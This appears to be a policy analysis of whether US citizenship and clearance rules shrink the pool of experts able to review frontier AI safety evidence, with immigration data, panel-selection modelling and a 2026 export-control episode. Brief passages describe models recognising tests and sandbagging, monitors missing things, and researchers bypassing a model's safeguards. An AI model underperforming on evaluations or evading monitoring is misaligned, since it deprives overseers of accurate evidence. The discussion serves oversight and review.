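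AI researchers may fare worse than the average immigrant, because many of them live in the areas where approvals fell furthest. At the San Jose office, which serves much of Silicon Valley, approvals fell from 9,041 to 317. At the Seattle office, near the headquarters of Microsoft and Amazon, they fell 90%. If every expert applied in San Jose, the 120 would shrink to about four. One office's figures for one quarter are weak evidence, since the agency can move staff or cases between offices, but an organiser who wants an early sign of recovery should look at these two offices first.

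Fewer people are applying as well. Gazeta News reports that applications in the quarter fell 35% at the Seattle office, 40% in Chicago and 48% in Phoenix, and that immigrant groups blame fear of enforcement. Someone who puts off applying in 2026 will not be a citizen in 2027 even if the agency clears its backlog. The government has also brought more cases to strip naturalised people of their citizenship, some against people who have been citizens for many years. A researcher who lost such a case would also lose her eligibility for a clearance.

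### How many researchers leave

In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Zhuang tested the claim that Chinese researchers are going home. They took the 100 authors in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who had first degrees from China and worked at US institutions, and looked up where each was in late 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

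Thirteen departures from a sample of 100 over six years is a loss of about 2.3% a year. The departures came during visa restrictions, a pandemic, and a run of prosecutions of Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed. In calmer times, about 90% of Chinese students who came for a doctorate stayed long term, so 87% is close to normal. Because the sample is small, the plausible range is roughly 79% to 92%. Everyone in it was already established in the United States by 2019, and students who arrived later may behave differently.

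The ten who went to China were few, but their departure is a serious loss for the United States in its competition with that country. Two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The effect on the American supply of reviewers depends on how many of the ten had become US citizens, and anyone who left within a few years of finishing a doctorate had probably not had time to.

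Broader data show a lower stay rate. *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering*, an article by Jauregui-Volpe for the Association of American Universities, reports federal figures on 44,450 people on temporary visas who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019. Of these, 32,650 (73%) were living in the United States in 2023. The figure covers every nationality and every science and engineering field, and it follows new graduates, who move more than established authors do. Because it describes one group at one date, it can't show whether the rate is rising or falling.

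For an organiser, the more troubling result in the Carnegie data is how many of the 87 work at companies. Forty are professors, six are finishing doctorates or postdoctoral research, and 41 are at companies, more than half of them at seven of the largest technology firms. Many moved there from universities after 2019. Those who went to a company that trains frontier models now have a conflict of interest in any review of its products. If American-born researchers have made the same move at a roughly similar rate, the developers have removed more independent reviewers from the pool than foreign countries have.

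Outdated skills could be an even larger loss. If hands-on knowledge of frontier models lasts three years without practice, a cleared official who moved from testing models to managing a budget in 2023 no longer counts as an expert. A professor without access to large models is in a similar position. Nobody measures this loss. Unlike emigration, it is reversible, since an agency could have these people work with a current model for a few months.

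### Who is still coming

Sheehan and Zhuang are more worried about arrivals. In 2019, 56% of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees were at US institutions. MacroPolo did not publish the same figure for 2022, but its other numbers suggest it fell to about a third. US institutions had 42% of all authors that year, and 38% of authors at US institutions had Chinese first degrees, so Chinese-educated researchers in America made up 16% of the sample (42% × 38%). Authors with Chinese first degrees in any country made up 47%.

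The same multiplication for 2019 is 59% × 27%, which is also 16%. Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions kept the same share of a larger conference, so there were probably more of them in 2022 than in 2019. They became a smaller part of the Chinese-educated total because the number working in China rose much faster. Both samples are small and predate the visa measures of 2025 and 2026. They support the claim that a larger proportion of China's best researchers stay in China, but not the claim that America had fewer Chinese researchers than before.

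More recent figures on work visas show increases at some companies and decreases at others. A Business Insider analysis reported by Business Today (2026) compared certified H-1B applications in the second quarters of fiscal 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's rose from 10 to 59, OpenAI's from 20 to 63 and Nvidia's from 641 to 765. Certified applications fell by 20% at Microsoft, 30% at Amazon and 64% at Google. Employers need this certification from the Labor Department before they can petition for a visa, so the figures don't count visas issued, and some applications may be for people already working in the country.

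The rise at the two AI developers is good evidence that they still want foreign researchers and think they can get them. But it won't add any cleared reviewers for years, because the new recruits aren't citizens and will work for the companies under review. If anything, it makes citizens a smaller share of the people who know the newest models best.

Overall demand for H-1B visas has dropped. USCIS received 211,600 valid registrations for the 2027 allocation, 38% fewer than the 343,981 of the year before. AI researchers may have been less affected. Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that about 1,000 H-1B recipients in fiscal 2024 worked in AI, at an average wage of $150,000, and that choosing applicants strictly by wage would have raised the number to 3,330. In December 2025, the government replaced its random lottery with one that gives better-paid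 applicants better odds. The new lottery favors high earners less than a strict ranking would, but it should help the same people. It may hurt new graduates on lower salaries. University researchers are exempt from the annual limit and are not included in the estimate.

### The $100,000 visa fee

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers who are abroad. It did not apply to renewals or to foreign students already in the United States, who make up a large share of new H-1B holders, according to The Korea Times' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). Luca would have been exempt, unlike a researcher hired from abroad with a doctorate from Zurich.

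Courts have disagreed about the $100,000 H-1B fee. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, and that case is now before the appeals court there. In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down as a tax the president had no power to impose, and on 24 July the First Circuit appeals court refused to suspend her ruling, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026). Trump extended the fee in September for another year. A judge in California then blocked it again, including the extension, and the government has appealed that order too. By late October USCIS had begun approving petitions filed without the fee, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* (2026). The agency says it will collect the fee again if the government wins, according to Kessie's *US courts block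 Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee as visa approvals resume* (2026).

The White House credits the 2025 order with a fall of nearly 97% in requests to process H-1B workers from abroad. Even if that is accurate, few of the people the order kept out could have held a clearance before about 2033. The $100,000 fee also wouldn't have stopped a developer that badly wanted someone. Raghu Shivakumar, a recruiter quoted by Business Today, called it "a rounding error" next to the cost of missing the right researcher. Universities and non-profit evaluators, where independent reviewers come from, can't afford the fee as easily.

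A proposal from August 2026 could do more damage in the long run. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) reports that the proposal would charge $103,265 for first-time H-1Bs under the annual limit, including those for applicants already in the country. The charge would apply to the new PhD graduates whom the existing fee doesn't cover, and they are the main source of future naturalised experts.

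### The senators' letter about the national laboratories

In January 2026, eleven senators, including Republicans Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese citizens from the department's laboratories. The Tribune (2026), relaying The Epoch Times, reported that around 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, "received clearance" to work there in fiscal 2024.

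None of the 3,200 received a security clearance, because a Chinese citizen cannot hold one. The department had approved them to enter a site or work on a particular project. Much of the laboratories' work is open science, and a visiting physicist may need approval to enter a site without ever seeing classified material. Anyone who reads the report literally will think the government has thousands of cleared Chinese nationals, and might count them as possible reviewers or as a breach of the citizenship rule.

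The senators cite China's security laws and its pressure on citizens abroad, and argue that the department can't properly vet so many applicants. Vetting thousands of people a year well is difficult. A complete ban would not remove any clearable experts from the current pool, but it would close one of the better routes for people to join it later. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher who spends years at a laboratory builds up a long record with American security staff. If she later naturalises, she has stronger evidence to support a clearance than someone who spent the same years at a start-up.

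### Number, share and demand

The easiest way to judge whether the absolute number of clearable experts is falling is to estimate how many must join each year to keep it constant. Suppose 2.3% leave the country each year, which is the rate in the Carnegie sample and probably too high for citizens, and another 2% retire. The pool of 2,200 would then lose about 95 people a year, and naturalisation at the 2026 rate would replace 34 of them. About 65 citizens would have to enter frontier work each year to replace the rest, allowing for a few who would fail an investigation. American universities gave about 960 computing doctorates to citizens and permanent residents in 2024, and developers also hire people without doctorates, so 65 looks easy to reach. The number is probably rising, unless skills go out of date faster than people renew them.

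The citizen share, by contrast, depends on naturalisation to stay steady, because most new computing doctorates go to people on temporary visas. With 130 fewer naturalisations a year among 5,000 experts, the share falls by 2.6 percentage points a year compared with what it would have been. The share could also rise if foreign students stopped coming and Luca's colleagues went home, but only because the field had shrunk, and no panel would have gained a reviewer.

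Demand has changed much faster than either, because the NSA's benchmark and the promises of outside evaluators all date from 2026. If two developers submit models in the same month, a panel of ten for the first model would leave only four of the estimated 14 cleared reviewers for the second.

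## Judging what a citizens-only panel loses

A panel limited to citizens who could pass an investigation is probably only slightly worse, on average, than one open to every nationality, because about 220 such citizens are independent and available and an organiser needs only five or ten. A panel limited to people who already hold clearances is much worse, because only 14 of them could serve, by the central estimate. Either limit can also leave the panel without a skill that only a few people in the country have, however good its members are on average.

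### What a reviewer has to be able to do

Suppose a developer reports that its new model solved 12% of a set of hacking tasks, and concludes that the model can't do much harm. A good reviewer checks the test before relying on the score. If a misconfigured server made half the tasks impossible, or the scoring program rejected correct answers, the 12% means little. People who have built such tests are more likely to notice these faults.

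She also has to judge whether the test drew out the model's full ability, a process evaluators call elicitation. A model that gets one attempt and ten minutes per task may fail where it would succeed with a hundred attempts, better tools or some extra training in hacking. Elicitation is largely a craft that people learn by working with recent models. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging. To check for sandbagging, the reviewer may have to read training records and logs from the systems that monitor the model, and know what those systems would miss.

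Understanding the threat is a separate skill from training models. The 12% is reassuring if the model solved textbook exercises, but alarming if it solved the one step that criminal hackers usually find hard. A government analyst who has never trained a model may see the difference at once, while an AI researcher may not be able to tell.

The reviewer must also be independent of the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off period when they move between industry and auditing. They also ask for deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that organisations that lack a skill subcontract or form consortia. Members of a panel can likewise have different strengths, as long as somebody covers each part of the evidence.

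Even an ideal panel would have limits. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest.

### Choosing the best five

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much quality a panel loses when it draws on a smaller pool. The model assumes that each expert's skill as a reviewer is a single number and that skill follows the same normal distribution (a bell curve) for every nationality. The organiser knows everyone's skill and picks the best five, so their expected skill depends only on the size of the pool.

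With no clearance rule, the central estimates leave 500 experts who are free of conflicts and available (5,000 × 40% × 25%). Of those 500, 275 are citizens, of whom 220 are likely to pass an investigation, and 14 are already cleared.

For a large pool, the average skill of the top fraction *p* is φ(*z*) ÷ *p*. Here *z* is the skill level that a fraction *p* of people exceed, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at that level. Five people out of 500 are the top 1%, so *z* is 2.33, φ(*z*) is 0.0267 and the average is about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The formula slightly overstates the average for small pools, and the table corrects for that.

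| Who may sit on the panel | Pool | Average skill of the best five, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of all experts below that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone independent and available | 500 | 2.6 | 99.6% |
| Citizens | 275 | 2.4 | 99.2% |
| Citizens likely to pass an investigation | 220 | 2.3 | 99.0% |
| People already cleared | 14 | 1.0 | 84% |

Removing 280 of the 500 people lowers the panel's quality by only 0.3 standard deviations, because a pool of 220 still contains several outstanding reviewers. The top five or so people are more than 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in the larger pool and more than 2.0 above it in the smaller one. The organiser loses some of her first choices but can replace them with people who are nearly as good.

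She can't do that with 14 people, because filling five seats takes more than a third of them, and the fifth-best is on average only about half a standard deviation above the mean. For a panel of ten, the average member is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean when chosen from the open pool, 2.1 when chosen from the citizens likely to pass, and 0.4 when chosen from the people already cleared.

The number already cleared could be nearer 40 if cleared experts are concentrated in government. The best five would then average 1.6, still well below 2.3. An agency would therefore improve its panel far more by getting promising citizens cleared before a model arrives than by winning an exemption from the citizenship rule.

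The citizenship rule weakens a panel more when the review needs a scarcer kind of expert. For example, only about 500 people have run dangerous-capability or alignment evaluations. About 50 of them are independent and available, and 22 of those are citizens likely to be cleared. The best five of the 50 average 1.7, and the best five of the 22 average 1.3. Only about one of the 50 is already cleared, so a panel of already cleared evaluators isn't possible.

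### Skills that only a few people have

Suppose a developer's safety case depends on a method for detecting sandbagging that only eight people in the country know well enough to check. Each has a 10% chance (40% × 25%) of being both independent and available, so the chance that at least one can serve is 57% (1 − 0.9⁸).

If that person must also be a citizen (55%) and likely to pass an investigation (80%), the 10% becomes 4.4%. The chance of getting at least one such person is then 1 − 0.956⁸, or 30%. That chance falls to about 2% if the person must already be cleared.

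| People in the country who know the technique | No clearance rule | Citizens likely to pass | Already cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 30% | 2% |
| 40 | 99% | 83% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 24% |

The citizenship rule therefore does little harm when a hundred people know a technique, but a lot when only eight do. The risks multiply when a file depends on several techniques. If it depends on three, each known to a different eight people, the chance of covering all three is 18% without the rule and 3% with it. The panel's average skill could look excellent in either case.

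These calculations treat the eight people as unrelated, but they may all have learned the method at the company under review. In that case none is independent, and the citizenship rule makes no difference. An organiser who can name the eight should call them. She may also be able to improve the odds without changing the law. If better pay or more notice raised the available share from 25% to 50%, the chance of getting a citizen who is likely to pass would rise from 30% to 52%, close to the 57% for an open panel.

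### Whether skill is equal across groups

In the model, citizens and non-citizens are equally skilled. If the non-citizens in the pool were half a standard deviation better on average, the best five people from the open pool would average 2.9 standard deviations above the citizens' mean, and about four of them would be non-citizens. The best five of the 220 citizens likely to pass would still average 2.3. The loss from a citizens-only panel would double, from 0.3 to 0.6, but would still be smaller than the loss from requiring existing clearances.

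A gap that large in research talent would probably show up in the lists of leading authors. If the 64% of computing doctorate holders who are foreign-born were on average half a standard deviation better than the native-born holders, they would make up nearly nine-tenths of the top 1%. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the foreign-born share of leading authors at only about 70%. The comparison is imperfect, because writing influential papers is different from reviewing safety evidence and, as the center notes, well-connected researchers tend to cite one another. But it gives no reason to expect a large difference in ability.

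Citizens and non-citizens are more likely to differ in experience than in talent. Immigrants with AI doctorates more often go to the top AI companies, and Fry and Glennon found that the difference persists after extensive statistical controls. They report that immigrant students had stronger ambitions to work in industry before they began their doctorates. Interviews suggested that companies also attract researchers because they have far more computing power than universities, so some of the most advanced research happens there. Recent hands-on skill with large models may therefore be more common among non-citizens.

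The same pattern also makes non-citizens less likely to be independent. Suppose 12% of citizens were unconflicted and available, but only 7.5% of non-citizens were. The open pool would still hold about 500 people, but 264 of them would be citizens likely to pass, and the loss from the rule would shrink to about 0.2.

Pay at the AI companies may also keep the best people off a government panel. If the top tenth of experts of every nationality never serve, the best five average 1.25 from an open pool and 1.21 from the citizens likely to pass. The difference almost disappears because both groups lose everyone above the same level. If the best citizens stayed away but the best non-citizens were still willing to serve, the loss would be more than one standard deviation. That seems unlikely, because the same companies employ many non-citizens.

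### How expertise affects the errors reviewers find

Nobody seems to have compared how well citizens-only panels and mixed panels review the safety evidence for an AI model, but research on journal reviewers, auditors and programmers gives some idea of how much individual skill matters.

Reviewers miss most errors. In a trial at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, Schroter, Black and colleagues (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers. They sent the papers to 607 reviewers, some of whom received training after the first paper. The average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, then 2.71 and 3.0 in the later ones, and training made little difference.

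A rate of 2.58 out of nine is about 29%. If five reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, the panel would find 82% of the errors on average. Raising each reviewer's rate to 35% would increase that to 88%, while adding two reviewers at the old rate instead would increase it to 91%. Real panels do worse because some errors are hard for everyone, but an organiser who loses her best candidates may be able to recover much of the loss with a larger panel.

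Training is a weaker remedy. A meta-analysis of randomised trials, cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), found that interventions aimed at reviewers improved review quality by 0.20 standard deviations.

Predicting who will review well is also hard. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers at an emergency-medicine journal with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews over four years. Academic rank, research grants and formal training in critical appraisal did not predict better reviews. Reviewers at university-run hospitals and those less than ten years out of training did somewhat better. Together, all the background variables scored only 0.52 or 0.53 at separating good reviews from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

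The journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly did poor work, so the study compares good reviewers with slightly better ones. The result still matters for the selection model, in which the organiser knows everyone's true skill. If her ranking of candidates has a correlation of 0.3 with their true skill, every average in the model shrinks to 30% of its value. The open panel then averages 0.8, the citizens likely to pass 0.7 and the people already cleared 0.3. An organiser who chooses by reputation therefore loses less from the citizenship rule, because even without it she would not have picked the five best candidates.

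A trial task may be a better way to choose reviewers than a CV. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) recruited students and recent graduates, most of whom had too little experience to review for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They asked each recruit to review one unpublished paper, and 134 did. They then invited the 52 who wrote the best reviews to review for the conference, and gave them some mentoring. Senior members of the programme committee later rated the novices' reviews at 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.08 for those of the 3,012 regular reviewers. The novices also wrote much longer reviews, although they rated their own expertise lower.

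The experiment can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of mentoring, and nearly all the novices came from five top American universities. But an agency could easily copy the method. It could give uncleared experts like Grace, the professor, an unclassified evaluation with known flaws, see how many each finds, and put the best performers forward for clearances.

Specific experience, unlike general seniority, seems to make a large difference. In *Static Code Analysis to Detect Software Security Vulnerabilities*, Baca, Petersen and colleagues (2009) asked industry developers to judge warnings from a tool that scans software for weaknesses. Only those with particular kinds of experience did better than chance. Experience with that type of tool more than doubled the number of correct answers, and experience with both the tool and security work almost tripled it.

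Auditors show a similar pattern. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, ran an experiment with teams that specialised in particular industries. Senior staff caught more mechanical errors and managers caught more conceptual ones, but neither group was effective outside its own industry. The relevant speciality can be narrower than an industry. A study described by NC State, which covered 2,047 public companies from 2003 to 2015, found that audit offices with more exposure to complex tax questions made fewer tax-related errors.

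These results fit the calculation about the eight specialists better than the one about averages. A panel would probably lose little if its organiser replaced a famous scientist with a less famous one, but it could lose a great deal if the only person who has tested models for sandbagging were replaced with a brilliant expert on image recognition.

Clear instructions can sometimes make up for a lack of expertise. In *Less is More*, Braz and Aeberhard (2022) had 150 participants review computer code in an online experiment. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, while a security checklist brought no significant further gain. A panel that knows exactly what to look for may therefore do better than a more expert panel with vague instructions.

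Software can take over part of the work too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI models on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The models caught the first set so easily that it was useless as a test, so the researchers had to plant subtler errors, some of them by deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice. A cleared panel could use such a tool for routine checks if it had one approved for classified files. It would need to avoid tools built on the model under review, and people would still have to judge elicitation and the threat.

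### Where existing evaluators work

Many of the people with the most relevant experience work outside the United States. Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive their users, started in London, and SaferAI, which rates how developers manage risk, is in Paris. The British government's AI Security Institute, also in London, is one of the largest public bodies that test frontier models. METR, by contrast, is based in Berkeley, California.

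The institute has recruited people directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary code for AI developers. They say it did this by sending its own head-hunters to California, paying technical staff much more than the government usually does, and greatly shortening the hiring process. They urged the European Union to do the same and to increase the safety unit of its AI Office to 100 people. The institute and the AI Office compete with American agencies for the same few experts.

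None of these organisations appears to publish its staff's nationalities. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a rough idea of how international the field is. Of its 48 authors, 18 list an institution based in Britain, France, Germany or Canada. Many of the 48 work on policy and may never have tested a model, and an institution's location doesn't establish an author's citizenship. Still, if the same proportion held for evaluators, an American organiser would be missing more than a third of the field even before checking anyone's citizenship.

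The model's 5,000 experts are all in the United States, so it understates what a worldwide panel could offer. If there were another 3,000 experts abroad, with the same shares free of conflicts and available, the open pool would grow from 500 to 800. That would raise the average of the best five by less than 0.2. The gain in rare skills would be larger. If four people abroad also knew the technique that eight people in the United States know, the chance of getting at least one of the twelve would be 72%, compared with a 30% chance of getting a citizen likely to be cleared.

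An organiser can ask each evaluation body how many of its staff are US citizens and how many hold clearances. The answers matter most for small groups. If METR's two best people on a particular test are both Canadian, hiring METR for a cleared review doesn't bring in the skill it is known for.

### Foreign-born scientists in the Manhattan Project

People who oppose the citizenship rule often point to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes Enrico Fermi's case in *Bringing Fermi in on the Bomb (1943)* (2012). Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, was an Italian citizen and therefore an "enemy alien" once Italy and the United States were at war.

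In September 1940, Vannevar Bush, who later oversaw the government's wartime research, was withholding information from Enrico Fermi until the Army gave its view. The Army cleared Fermi after "a good deal of protest", and then only for a small part of the work at Columbia University, in a subordinate role. As late as the summer of 1941, he needed a 90-day permit to visit a short list of American cities. Bush obtained full clearance for him in late 1942, and cited his case to argue that the project needed a security system independent of the Army and Navy. Fermi did not become a US citizen until 1944. By then, officials considered him so important to the project that he had a bodyguard and was not allowed to fly.

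Wellerstein doubts that the bomb project would have worked without scientists of German, Hungarian and Italian descent. He names Fermi, Hans Bethe, Leo Szilard, Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner, Emilio Segrè and Klaus Fuchs. Alan Carr, a historian at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bombs, says that the work "would not have gotten done" without the various groups who took part. His list is broader and includes women and Hispanic and Native American people as well as refugees and British scientists.

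Neither historian is describing a citizenship rule. Wigner had become an American in 1937, Bethe and Teller in 1941, and Szilard in March 1943, just before Los Alamos began its main work. A rule like today's would have admitted all four if they had passed an investigation. It would have excluded Fermi, Segrè and Fuchs, along with British scientists such as Rudolf Peierls, who led a group in the laboratory's Theoretical Division. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Peierls and Otto Frisch had also written the memorandum that first interested the British and American authorities in atomic weapons. The loss would have been serious, but much smaller than losing every foreign-born scientist.

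Fuchs is the best argument for a citizens-only rule. He had fled Nazi Germany, become a British subject in 1942 and come to Los Alamos with the British mission. He gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and was not caught until he confessed in 1950. Wellerstein calls him "an important contributor" to the project "for all his spying". The Americans had relied on British vetting. A rule that admitted only US citizens would have kept Fuchs out, but it would not have stopped Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who were both born in America and also passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

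The Manhattan Project is only partly comparable to an AI review. It had to invent something, and a single person's idea could save months of work. A review panel checks what others have built, so it depends less on one exceptional mind and more on having someone competent for each part. The balance of risk also differs, because Fermi worked on the bomb for years and there was probably no substitute for him, while a reviewer may see a file for 30 days and usually has several possible replacements. The history supports an exception for the rare person whom no one can replace, which is how the LAA is supposed to work, but it is weak evidence for opening every panel to non-citizens.

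### The case for a competent, cleared panel

Defenders of a cleared panel can reply that a review needs people who are good enough, not the best five in the country. If "good enough" means at least one standard deviation above the average expert, about 79 of the 500 people in the open pool qualify, as do about 35 of the 220 citizens likely to pass. Either group could fill several panels, so on this view a citizens-only panel loses almost nothing.

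Whether the 14 people already cleared are enough depends on how skilled the reviewers must be. If they need only match the average expert, there is a 91% chance that at least five of the 14 qualify. If they must be one standard deviation better than that, the chance falls to 6%. An organiser should therefore decide what the review requires before she looks at who is available, or she may be tempted to lower the standard to fit the list.

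Cleared specialists may also be better than the model implies, because it treats skill as a single number. Daniel, who works at a national laboratory, may have spent years studying how foreign governments attack American networks. He would know which of an AI model's abilities would help them, which most academics have no way of finding out. The experiment by Baca and colleagues supports the idea that knowledge of security adds to knowledge of a tool. But to close the whole gap in the model, the 14 cleared people would have to be, on average, 1.3 standard deviations better than other experts across all the work of a review. An advantage that large is plausible for judging a cyber threat but hard to believe for elicitation, since few of them have worked on a frontier model.

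Cleared reviewers' strongest advantage is access. Suppose a file contains ten serious flaws, all equally hard to find, and four are in classified material. An outstanding uncleared reviewer who finds half of the six flaws she can see will find three on average. A cleared reviewer who finds 35% of all ten will average 3.5. In general, the cleared reviewer finds more if her success rate, divided by the other reviewer's, is higher than the share of flaws that both can see. A good summary of the classified part would help the uncleared reviewer, but its writer has to recognise a flaw to mention it.

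By the same arithmetic, the outstanding reviewer is the better choice when little of the file is classified. If a file has a hundred unclassified pages and two classified ones, nearly all the flaws are likely to be in the hundred, so it would be wasteful to choose every panel member for the sake of the two. The exception is a file in which the two classified pages decide the verdict, for example because they show that the model can break into a system the developer never tested. Someone with a clearance and real skill in testing models then has to read them, and it may be worth accepting a weaker reviewer for the rest of the file to get that person.

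## Bringing in experts who cannot be cleared

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign staff, could use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

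The models had been out for three days. Both run on the same underlying system, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade the company to pause the release, and wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). The New York Times reported that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to remove them (NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*).

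The Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped it for Mythos 5, but only for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he dropped it for all users of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

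A safety review under way on 12 June would have lost its foreign members that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test the model's safeguards before the launch. Under the terms of the letter, the institute would have needed a licence to carry on. In the exemption of 26 June, Lutnick approved whole organisations, including their foreign staff, without a separate decision on each person. An evaluation group could prepare by asking for similar approval before a review starts, though Lutnick kept the right to change his list at any time.

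### Who needed a licence

Permanent residents did not need a licence. Lutnick required one for release "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the export regulations exclude citizens and lawful residents from that term. The order therefore covered Luca, who is on a temporary visa, but not Farah, who has a green card.

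Many accounts did not make this distinction clear. Anthropic's statement described the order as covering "any foreign national", and Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that it covered the company's "non-citizen employees". Both descriptions would include Farah. She lost access to the models as a customer anyway, as did every American customer. Anthropic did not say in either statement whether it treated permanent residents on its staff differently from other foreign employees.

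Of the 11,700 non-citizens with American computing doctorates who were working in the United States in 2023, only 3,350 were on temporary visas. The other 70% or so can work on a review without any export licence if the organiser can keep the topic unclassified. The share who would need a licence is probably higher at the AI companies, which hire many recent graduates.

If the directive applied to every company, permanent residents could keep working on frontier models and companies could apply for licences for their other foreign staff. A company would still lose many of its newest recruits while it waited for those licences. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* overstated the effect when it suggested that applying the directive this widely might make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them.

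According to The Information, as cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, some officials had floated a general rule barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but industry opposition kept it out of the executive order of 2 June. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told his staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that it needed to hire from anywhere in the world (The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026)). No general rule followed, but the letter of 12 June had much the same effect at one company for two weeks, and Commerce could send another letter to any developer.

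It isn't clear that the law allows this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export. A person who types questions into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code, so it is hard to say what technology Anthropic has released to them.

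Commerce could reply that a foreign company can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never settle the question. For now, a foreign reviewer who only queries a model faces less legal risk than one who handles its weights.

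### Export-controlled evidence

Reading a model's answer may count as an export even if using the model does not. The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology that also has military uses. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If Luca's employer shows him a controlled document, it has legally exported the document to Italy.

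AI models complicate the rule because they can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. A tester who asks an unreleased model for help with a chemical weapon might receive a controlled answer, and the release happens as soon as she reads it.

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have dealt with deemed exports for decades through technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Commerce expects a plan to cover management's commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The Just Security article recommends that AI companies adopt such plans but log each person's prompts and the model's responses, whereas most firms log who opened which file.

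The same method would work for a review panel. Before the panel meets, the developer goes through its evidence and marks the controlled documents and any tests likely to produce controlled answers. Farah can work on all of the evidence. A French member on a temporary visa can read the unmarked documents at once. She can also read some of the marked ones without a licence, because the rules contain exceptions for citizens of partner countries. The developer needs a licence that names her before she can read the rest.

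Licences are slow to obtain, and each covers only one person. The application includes the person's CV, which officials check for signs that she might pass the technology on. The company has to keep her away from the controlled work until they decide. An organiser who has a model for only 30 days would therefore have to apply before the model arrived.

#### Limits for Chinese citizens

Chinese citizens have no comparable exception, so each of them needs a licence for controlled civilian technology. Under the stricter arms-export rules, known as ITAR, the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese citizens. A developer can't always tell beforehand which rules a model's answer will fall under. The Just Security article concludes that companies may have to keep some employees out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, including certain biological, chemical and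 nuclear tests.

A Chinese citizen could still do many review tasks, such as checking the statistics behind a developer's claims or examining how it monitors its models, as long as the material contains no weapons information. A green card would remove the need for a licence, because she would no longer count as a foreign person, but she would probably wait years for one.

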